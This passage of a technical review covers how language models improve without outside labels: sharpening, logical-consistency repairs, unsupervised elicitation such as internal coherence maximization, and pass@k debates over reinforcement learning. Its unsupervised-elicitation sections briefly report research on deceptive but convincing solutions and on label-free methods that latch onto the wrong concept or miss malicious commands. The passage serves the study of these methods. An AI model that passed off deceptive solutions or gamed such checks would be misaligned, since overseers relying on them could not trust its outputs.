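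Released models show a similar pattern, although they have also learned from outside rewards and examples. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models with the versions their developers had trained further to follow instructions and use tools. Each model made 128 attempts at each task in three sets of multi-step tasks, including WebShop, which simulates shopping on a website. The base version of Gemma-4-31B never solved 12.4% of the WebShop tasks and solved the rest only some of the time. The further-trained version solved 26% every time but never solved 44%.

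Oh and colleagues summarise the change in one number, the *sharpening tax*. For each task that a model fails on the first attempt, they count the failures before the first success and divide by the largest possible count, which is 127 for 128 attempts. A task the model never solves counts as zero. The average over these tasks shows how much the model benefits from retries, and the sharpening tax is the base model's average minus the further-trained model's. The tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and task set.

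A positive tax doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost anything. If the base model first solves a task on attempt 65 and the further-trained model on attempt 2, the tax is positive even though the latter is better. The WebShop percentages are clearer evidence of a loss because they count the tasks that a model never solved.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It cannot isolate the effect of sharpening because the developers have not fully disclosed their training methods. The researchers gave only the base models special instructions and a more lenient parser for their commands, since these made the further-trained models perform worse. They also turned off the further-trained models' extended reasoning where possible, which may have hidden some of their abilities.

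Some of the loss seems avoidable. Oh and colleagues trained a model with rewards for solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In one version, they raised the sampling temperature for puzzles the model kept failing and lowered it for those it had mastered. With ordinary training, the model solved 46.5% of puzzles on a single attempt and 55.0% at least once in 128 attempts. Adjusting the temperature this way raised these figures to 61.1% and 69.7%. The base model solved 20.7% on a single attempt but 76.6% at least once in 128, so the improved method still lost some puzzles that the base model could occasionally solve.

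### Hidden, implied and absent knowledge

Sharpening seems best suited to hidden knowledge, but early evidence on facts was discouraging. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions. The largest answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised that by less than one percentage point. They concluded that a model either has the relevant fact or does not, and that judging its own answers adds little.

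Davidson and colleagues found that this depends on how well a model has learned the fact. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight models on ten paraphrases of each. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to recognise them.

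GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models behaved similarly with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither produce nor recognise the answer for facts with very little coverage on the web. With more coverage they could recognise it but not produce it, and with still more they could do both. A large collection of trivia may contain mostly facts with either very little coverage or a lot, which would explain the small gap that Song and colleagues measured.

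For a self-training loop to work, however, the model must not only recognize the right answer but also sometimes produce it and score it above its other answers. The scoring can fail after a fact changes. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If both appear among the samples, the model's judgments can't be used to choose between them.

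For implied knowledge, sharpening can make a derivation reliable if the model already finds it sometimes. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 20 may learn to solve it almost every time. It still has to write out the steps, because best-of-N training replaces many attempts with one but doesn't shorten the reasoning within an attempt. The loop also has no fixed rules for rejecting an invalid derivation that is more probable than a valid one. Success on easy problems might carry over to harder ones, as it can in a loop with a proof checker. Song and colleagues consider this possible, but the only extra gain they observed came from better formatting.

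Sharpening doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, and it removes the inconsistency that can reveal when the model is guessing. A model guessing a stranger's birthday may give mostly different dates when asked 20 times, but after sharpening its answers are as consistent as those of a model that knows the date.

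## Making a model's beliefs consistent to make them more accurate

Sharpening compares different answers to the same question. A closed loop can also compare a model's answers to related questions, because logic limits which combinations can be true. If a model accepts both a claim and its negation, one of those judgements must be wrong, whatever the facts are. Several methods try to make a model more accurate by making its beliefs more consistent with the rules of logic and probability.

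### A repair that always reduces error

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Subtracting half the excess from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, the nearest pair that adds up to 1.

One way to measure the error is to square the difference between each statement's probability and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then add up the squares.

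| Probabilities for the claim and its negation | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (the model) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (nearest consistent pair) | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (another consistent pair) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving to the nearest consistent pair lowers the error by 0.02 whether the claim is true or false. Other consistent pairs don't have this guarantee. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5, for example, raises the error if the claim is true.

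We can see why by drawing each pair as a point on a graph. The consistent pairs form a straight line that contains both possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest path from the model's point to this line meets it at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the old squared distance to the truth therefore equals the new squared distance plus the squared length of the move, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

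The guarantee covers the total error but not each belief separately. If the claim is true, lowering its probability from 0.7 to 0.6 makes that belief less accurate, but the error in the other belief falls by more.

### The general theorem

The statistician Bruno de Finetti extended this reasoning to any finite set of claims. Write down every combination of truth values that logic allows, as a list of ones and zeros. A set of beliefs obeys the rules of probability exactly when it is a weighted average of these lists. If the beliefs b break the rules and b* is the nearest set that obeys them, then for every possible truth v

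‖v − b*‖² ≤ ‖v − b‖² − ‖b* − b‖².

The gain can be larger than the guaranteed minimum. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Rex is a dog" and 0.6 to "Rex is an animal". Every dog is an animal, so consistency requires the second probability to be at least as high as the first. The nearest consistent beliefs are 0.7 for both. Moving to them reduces the total squared error by 0.02 if Rex is a dog, by 0.02 if he isn't an animal, and by 0.22 if he is some other animal.

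Later work showed that the result doesn't depend on squaring the errors. The philosopher James Joyce argued for it with a broader class of accuracy measures in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). Predd and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules*, proved it for every continuous scoring rule that gives forecasters a reason to report their true probabilities. Each rule measures distance differently, so the best repair can depend on the rule.

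Mohri, Schneider and Wu apply the same geometry to language models in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025). They call a model coherent if it gives the same answer probabilities to prompts that mean the same thing. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a question and 0.5 for a paraphrase of it, setting both to their average, 0.7, lowers the total squared error by 0.08 whether the right answer is yes or no. They prove that moving a model to the nearest coherent one brings it closer to the ideal model by at least the distance moved.

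The basic theorem assumes that the ideal model is coherent, so the two prompts must have the same answer. If a developer wrongly treats two different questions as paraphrases, and the model correctly answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other with certainty, the repair makes it give "yes" and "no" equal probability on both. The theorem also requires that any mixture of two permitted models is permitted. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't meet this condition, so fine-tuning can only approximate the repair.

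Mohri and colleagues also prove a kind of converse, that any mechanism with a similar guarantee must amount to a projection of this type. They therefore call coherence a necessary principle for provable self-improvement. That claim is too broad for self-improvement in general, because a loop with a proof checker can improve without such a guarantee.

### Why the guaranteed gain is small

The theorem doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. The repair is a fixed calculation on the model's own beliefs, so the repaired beliefs cannot contain more information about the truth than the originals. They may contain less, since beliefs of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation are repaired to the same pair as 0.65 and 0.45. As in the coin example, the error can fall because the model makes better use of the information it has. Repairing the beliefs in a claim and its negation lowers the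 error by the same amount whether the claim is true or false, so the repair provides no evidence about which it is.

If the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 + e, the repair reduces the squared error by e²/2. The largest possible reduction is 0.5, when the model is certain of both, and the repaired beliefs are then 0.5 and 0.5, the same as a blind guess. In the original example, the repair reduces a squared error of at least 0.34 by only 0.02. The difference between the two probabilities stays at 0.2, so the model's yes-or-no answer doesn't change.

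Larger gains are possible if a model's mistakes are independent. Suppose a model answers each of nine wordings of a question correctly 70% of the time. If its mistakes on different wordings are independent, the majority answer is right 90% of the time. If it makes the same mistake on all nine, the majority answer is right only 70% of the time. No theorem about consistency shows which case real models are closer to, so researchers have had to test it.

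### Early methods for repairing beliefs

*BeliefBank* (2021), by Kassner and colleagues, stored a language model's yes-or-no answers together with a list of rules, such as "a bird is an animal". When answers broke the rules, a constraint solver searched for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty, with larger penalties for reversing answers the model was more confident about. The system also added relevant earlier answers to the model's input when it posed new questions.

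Suppose a model accepts "a whale is a mammal" with a confidence of 0.9 and "a whale is a fish" with 0.6, and the two conflict under a rule that nothing is both. The solver correctly rejects the belief with lower confidence. If the confidences were swapped, it would reject the true belief instead.

ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaced the written rules with a second model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A solver then chose the best combination of candidate answers. Neither system was strictly a closed loop, because people supplied the rules for one and labelled the training examples for the other's second model. Both revised the answers without changing the original model's parameters.

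Deductive Closure Training, by Akyürek and colleagues (2024), also changes the model's parameters. The model starts with some statements and writes others that follow from them or contradict them. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true, selects the most probable consistent set and trains on it. The starting statements can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.

Making a model's beliefs consistent can make implied or hidden knowledge easier to use. From "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk", a model can derive "the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk is Oasis" and train on both, so that it can name the venue when given the band, or the band when given the venue. If the original statement were false, the model would learn the mistake in both directions.

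Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used consistency to evaluate predictions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. One of their measures is the profit a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening should be willing to pay 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it happens, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A trader who sells the forecaster both bets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens, making a certain profit of 20 cents. De Finetti had used bets of this kind to justify the rules of probability. Forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to make better predictions, but that correlation doesn't mean that removing a forecaster's contradictions would make it as good as one that had few to begin with.

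*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) uses the term "vacuous coherence" for models that rarely contradict themselves because they commit to neither a claim nor its negation. It also describes models that are confidently wrong even though their probabilities add up correctly.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues looked for consistency in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". A probe reads the model's activity on each text and outputs the probabilities p₊ and p₋. Training adjusts the probe to reduce

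(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The squared sum is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 have a loss of 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for two outputs of 0.5.

The probe is trained without correct answers, but the loss doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". A probe that gives every true statement 0.05 and every false one 0.95 has the same loss as a probe with those values swapped. Researchers commonly report whichever direction scores better, which takes one bit of information from the correct answers.

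The method also has a more serious ambiguity. Suppose each prompt mentions that a character, Alice, thinks the answer is "yes" or "no". A probe that detects agreement with Alice gives opposite outputs for the two texts, so it satisfies the formula as well as a probe for truth would. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this failure in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, where the probe found the character's opinion instead of the right answer.

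### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stronger requirement than logical consistency. Its method, *internal coherence maximization*, takes unlabelled examples, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for true/false labels that fit together according to the model. The model then trains on these labels.

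They call the main part of the score *mutual predictability*. For each example xᵢ with label yᵢ, the model sees all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to yᵢ. The score adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples).

The score is high when the model can infer each label from the others, as it can if all the labels follow a single concept that it has learned. Some useless labellings also score well. If every label is "true", for instance, each one is easy to predict from the rest. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract I(D), the number of logical contradictions, and maximise

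U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The logical rules are very simple. Two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

One of their examples has four claims about harmlessness:

- lying is more harmless than honesty
- honesty is more harmless than lying
- cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code
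- writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The logical rule requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. In two of them, the labels follow different concepts in the two pairs, for example by favouring honesty in one pair and cheating in the other. Of the other two, one favours honesty and correct code, and the other favours lying and cheating. The model's existing idea of "harmless" makes the labelling that favours honesty and correct code more probable. Mutual predictability can therefore determine the direction of the labels, which contrast-consistent search does not.

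### Searching for the labels

With 2,000 examples there are 2^2000 possible labellings, far too many to compare. The method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label. The search favours unlabelled examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the other labels.
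4. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent combinations for the pair and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise undo it.

T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 when T is 10, but only a 0.7% chance when T is 1. This lets it explore early on and makes it stricter later. It can also return to old labels and correct mistakes. Starting with labels that were all wrong lowered accuracy only moderately.

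### Results without labels

Wen and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with Llama 3 models trained only to predict text. The models had to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that often attract popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also had to decide which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows percentage accuracy on separate test examples.

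| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Blog authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence maximization | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Answer key (for Alpaca, human judgements) | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | not reported |

Labels from the search worked almost as well as the correct ones. On Alpaca they worked better than human labels, but each human label in the training data came from only one person, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. The five people who tried the blog task were right about 60% of the time, so the model could make a distinction that the people who might have labelled its training data mostly couldn't.

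The researchers were suspicious of these results, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels, and one of them replicated it independently with another model and different code. They also compared the method's labels with an equally accurate set with random errors. Training examples with the method's labels worked much better, possibly because even its mistakes fitted the model's understanding of the task.

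When asked without examples, the Llama models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. The improvement over these scores is large, but part of it may come from the labelled examples showing the model what the task is. Consistent labels can teach a model how to use its knowledge without adding to it. Correct answers in a benchmark may also share a style, such as cautious wording, and labels that followed that style would be predictable from one another too.

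The researchers supplied some outside information, for instance by choosing the problems and specifying which answers contradicted each other, but the labels came from the model. The answers to be judged were also already in the data, so the model didn't need to be able to produce them.

In a larger test, the team labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus compared this assistant with one trained on Anthropic's human labels. The two were about equal on average, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming.

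With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets, where most of the others were close to guessing. The search may bring out much of what a model can already judge, but human labels can still help on hard questions.

### What the search could not find

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method should fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned it, and asked the model to decide which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing.

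The model had no knowledge of this preference. It can recognise the word "sun", but nothing in it connects that word with this person's taste. Labels based on "sun" would be consistent, but so would labels based on rhyme or length. The method finds only *salient* concepts, which are prominent enough in the model for a few labels to bring them out.

Removing the logical rules from the score made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave everything the same label. The researchers concluded that the method succeeded mainly because of mutual predictability, and that the logical rules served mostly to prevent such collapses. The squared-error theorem is about the rules of probability alone, so it explains little of the improvement.

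### Self-improvement as coherence optimization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory that fits these results better. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Without the minus sign, χ is the number of bits needed to describe all the answers to someone who has the model, so the most coherent answers are also the most compressible. In χ, each answer's probability depends on the answers before it, whereas in mutual predictability each label's probability depends on all the other labels.

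In the paper's example, a model expects 30% of people to put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split evenly among four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination and takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 bits for mustard and ketchup. But taken separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries.

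With the same numbers, answering "mayonnaise" twice gives the best chance of getting both answers right (30% instead of 17.5%), but lowers each answer's chance of being right from 35% to 30%. A loop that maximises coherence can therefore lower the average accuracy of individual answers even when the model's probabilities are perfect.

Qiu and colleagues maximise coherence by repeatedly picking one question and drawing a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Under certain conditions, this procedure eventually produces each set of answers with probability proportional to 2^(βχ), where χ measures the set's coherence, so raising β favours the most coherent sets more strongly. This is sharpening applied to a whole set of answers instead of a single response, and it raises the same question of where the improvement comes from.

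Their answer is that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They consider a learner that has N labelled examples and prefers answers with a short description, and prove that the gap between its accuracy on those examples and its overall accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

A model that resembles the source of the correct answers needs fewer bits to describe them, which makes the bound tighter. But the bound is still loose. If the answers take 100 bits to describe, N is 1,000 and δ is 0.05, accuracy on the labelled examples could differ from overall accuracy by 32 percentage points.

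The theorem also requires labelled examples, while the methods it is supposed to explain have none. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining data serves as the labelled examples, but this depends on an equivalence that is only a conjecture. They also warn that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best in practice.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered sets of 100 GSM8K questions, using its own current answers to other questions as examples. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the right answers. On questions outside the set, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. Meta reports 44.4% for this model under different test conditions, so the procedure may have recovered an existing ability rather than extended it.

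Most of the gains came in about the first 20 rounds, and then accuracy levelled off. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because the model can only take in a limited amount of text and the procedure never changes its parameters. In early trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow set of answers, which the researchers think were highly coherent but less accurate. They made the runs more stable by drawing half of the new answers as if the model had seen only its original examples, which limits how far early mistakes can spread.

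### Facts a model recognises but cannot produce

A consistency check can use knowledge that doesn't show up when a model answers directly. Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to recognise facts before they can produce them. In their example, two people disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game, and one of them is right. GPT-5.4 produced the right score for games of that period about half the time, but when given a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

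If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70.4% of the time, only Bob's 2.4%, both 9.6%, and neither 17.6%. Exactly one of the scores is right, so accepting both or neither is inconsistent. A loop that discards the inconsistent verdicts keeps about 73% of the disputes, and the model accepts Alice's score in 97% of those. Labels this accurate could be good training data, although Davidson and colleagues did not test self-training.

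In the example, Alice supplies the right score, which a self-training loop would have to produce itself. The example also depends on the model's errors being independent. They may not be when a fact has changed, because people writing about the new fact rarely mention that the old answer is out of date, and the model may then accept both.

Davidson and colleagues found traces of this in weekly music charts. When given a wrong song for a chart position, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held that position a week earlier or later. A consistency rule can show that two songs weren't both number one in the same week, but it can't determine which one was. More reasoning didn't close the gap between recognising and producing facts either, and it made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

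### Consistent but false

A perfectly consistent set of beliefs can be almost entirely wrong. For example, there are 2^200 ways to label 100 unrelated claims and their negations true or false. Consistency requires each claim and its negation to have opposite labels, which leaves 2^100 labellings, only one of them completely correct. Reversing every label in the correct one produces a labelling that is equally consistent but wrong about every claim.

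Defenders of these methods can reply that beliefs are usually related. Someone who claims that a bridge opened in 1950 must also explain photographs of it from 1930, and each new falsehood makes the next one harder to reconcile with the rest. Mutual predictability uses many such connections that nobody has written down as rules.

Qiu and colleagues found some evidence for this reply. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and then for solutions that were incorrect but convincing. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them directly. But the honest solutions to related problems helped predict one another more than the deceptive ones did. The prompt did not ask for errors that supported one another across problems, and such errors might be harder to detect.

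The objection from Farquhar and colleagues is harder to answer, because a wrong labelling can follow a real pattern that the model knows well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with several methods that are given no labels. They didn't test internal coherence maximization, but they included a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. In that method, a model labels a set of examples, then labels them all again after reading its first labels.

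The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to math problems and added a distraction to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with that solution. Most stayed within five points of their original accuracy when the distraction was extra punctuation, and within two points when it was a change of tense. More prominent distractions seem to do more harm.

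They also used public statements with two sets of labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt specified factual correctness, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better. The methods had found a real distinction but not the one specified, so the errors were not random and more examples would not average them out.

Two other conditions caused problems for the unsupervised methods. When the training examples were sequences of computer commands and 99% or 100% of them were harmless, the methods ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, and the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

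A small amount of outside information might help. If a model has eight salient ways to label a dataset, choosing the right one takes only three bits, so a few correctly labeled examples could be enough. Canavan and colleagues tried a version of this by combining contrast-consistent search with correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. They also combined many probes, hoping one would track the truth. Both approaches helped in some tests, but neither was reliable.

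Wen and colleagues likewise expect people to keep checking whether a model has understood a concept as intended. Developers most want such methods for tasks whose answers nobody can label, but those are also the tasks where it is hardest to notice that the model has learned to label something else.

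## How to tell new ability from ability the model already had

Sharpening makes a model better at giving answers it could already produce, while a training cycle with a proof checker may lead it to answers it could not produce before. It is hard to tell which has happened in a real model, because "the base model could not do this" has no clear meaning on its own. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so every finite text also has a probability above zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). In principle, then, any base model can already write a correct proof of any provable theorem. Anyone who claims that a base model could not produce an answer therefore has to specify a number of tries.

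### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If the chance per try is one in a million, that falls to 0.03%. Both models would almost certainly fail on a single try, but only the first is likely to succeed within a practical number of tries.

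Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the sample are all wrong. If two of ten answers are correct, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting c/n into the first formula instead would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average. Researchers then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

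A model that fails every try at a problem may still have a small chance of solving it. If that chance is 0.3% per try, the model will fail all 1,024 tries about one time in 20.

Lucky guesses can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. A high pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k tries) on such problems is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone also checks the reasoning.

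### Base models that catch up

The dispute is about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model is rewarded when its final answer matches an answer key or its program passes a set of tests. The key and the tests come from outside the model, so this training isn't a closed loop. If even this training only raised the odds of answers the model could already give, a closed loop would be unlikely to do more.

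Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from, using problems in mathematics, programming and image reasoning. The trained models solved more problems on a single try. With tens or hundreds of tries at each problem, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

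They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed its progress on 821 others. The figures are percentages of those 821 problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-try accuracy almost tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by five points. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

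Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its tries, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Part of that evidence is the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's responses, which they measured on only two problems. They also tried six training algorithms, and one of them, Reinforce++, ended slightly above the base model at pass@256 on all three sets of problems, by at most 0.6 points. Together, the results suggest that short training barely changed the range of problems the model could solve, and that longer training with one common algorithm narrowed it.

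### Problems that the base model did not solve

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training does extend the range of problems a model can solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept its answers varied, partly by penalising it for moving too far from a reference model and periodically replacing that reference. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling.

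Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models question by question, with up to 16,384 tries on some tasks. Four of them had also worked on *ProRL*, so they had no obvious motive to find fault with it. The base model and the later ProRL model both solved 2,388 questions. The ProRL model also solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes must be due to chance. If each model has a one-in-n chance of solving a question on each try and makes n tries, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model succeeds and the same chance that only the base model does. Chance alone would therefore produce about as many gains as losses, but there were nearly four losses for every gain. All eight trained models that Wu and colleagues examined lost more questions than they gained, though for some the difference was only a few questions.

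The averages hide large differences between tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the earlier ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one try and the base model 12%, yet both solved every puzzle within 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of tries shown. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that model size mattered too. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version given enough tries, but a 32-billion-parameter one didn't. On logic puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models had not.

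One explanation is that people publish so much mathematics and code that the base model has already been trained on most of the useful methods. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this with controlled experiments. Pass@128 rose above the base model's level only if the original training had included little of the task and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

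### A task in which every step is visible

Nobody can list everything a commercial model was trained on, so the most informative recent experiments use invented tasks. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and earned a reward only if the format and the last letter were right.

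The harder problems were too long to solve within 256 tokens by applying one rule at a time. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries, although its training had included only the three easier levels.

The trained model had learned shortcuts. It went straight from "bae" to "a" instead of going through "bc", and the original training data never contained that step. The model first became more reliable at single rules, and these combined steps became common only after thousands of rounds of training.

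The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. From examples, it had learned only to remove one part of a circuit at a time. On circuits too long for that approach, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 such circuits within 16 tries, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut.

These results depend on the length limit as well as on the number of tries. Given more than 256 tokens, the base model might have solved the hard strings one rule at a time. Training may therefore have given the model a shorter route to answers it could already reach with more computation, a case of amortization. The shortcuts are still new, and they follow from rules the model already knew.

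### Why many rounds can reach further than many tries

A round of training changes q, the probability that the model gives a particular answer on a single try. Sampling the base model more often leaves q the same, and k tries find the answer with a probability of at most kq. Ten times as many tries therefore reach answers that are at most about ten times rarer.

Suppose the base model solves the first problem in a series once in 100 tries, and is 100 times less likely to solve each later problem than the one before it. Its chance of solving the fourth is then one in 100 million per try. Suppose also that learning to solve one problem raises the model's chance of solving the next to one in 100 per try. A training loop that makes 500 tries per round has about a 97% chance of solving all four problems in four rounds. If the base model made the same 2,000 tries on the fourth problem alone, its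 chance of solving it would be 0.002%. However many tries the base model gets, a long enough series contains a problem it will almost never solve.

This requires a series of problems without large gaps, and learning that carries over from each to the next. It also requires enough successes to learn from. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many are needed. The researchers trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the original training data showed switching to the hammer at that point.

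The researchers' algorithm compares attempts at the same puzzle in groups, so the model learns nothing from a group with no successes. Across 400 runs, the expected number of groups with at least one success using the hammer predicted whether the model would learn to switch. The chance of learning was 10% when about 10 such groups were expected, 50% at 35 and 90% at 80.

For example, if one attempt in 10,000 succeeds with the hammer, a standard run of 102,400 attempts in small groups contains about ten successful groups and will probably fail. A run with eight times as many attempts will probably succeed. The experimental results are consistent with this. None of 90 standard runs learned the switch when the original data showed it in at most one in 232 relevant decisions. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the one-in-232 level.

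An experiment that finds no new ability may therefore have stopped too early. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, the model attempted each training problem only about 230 times, so a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 would rarely have appeared. But longer training doesn't guarantee success, and an unsuccessful run can make a rare solution even less likely. In the key-and-hammer runs that failed, training reduced the small probability that the base model gave the switch by between a quarter and a half. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly traces the fall in pass@k to problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

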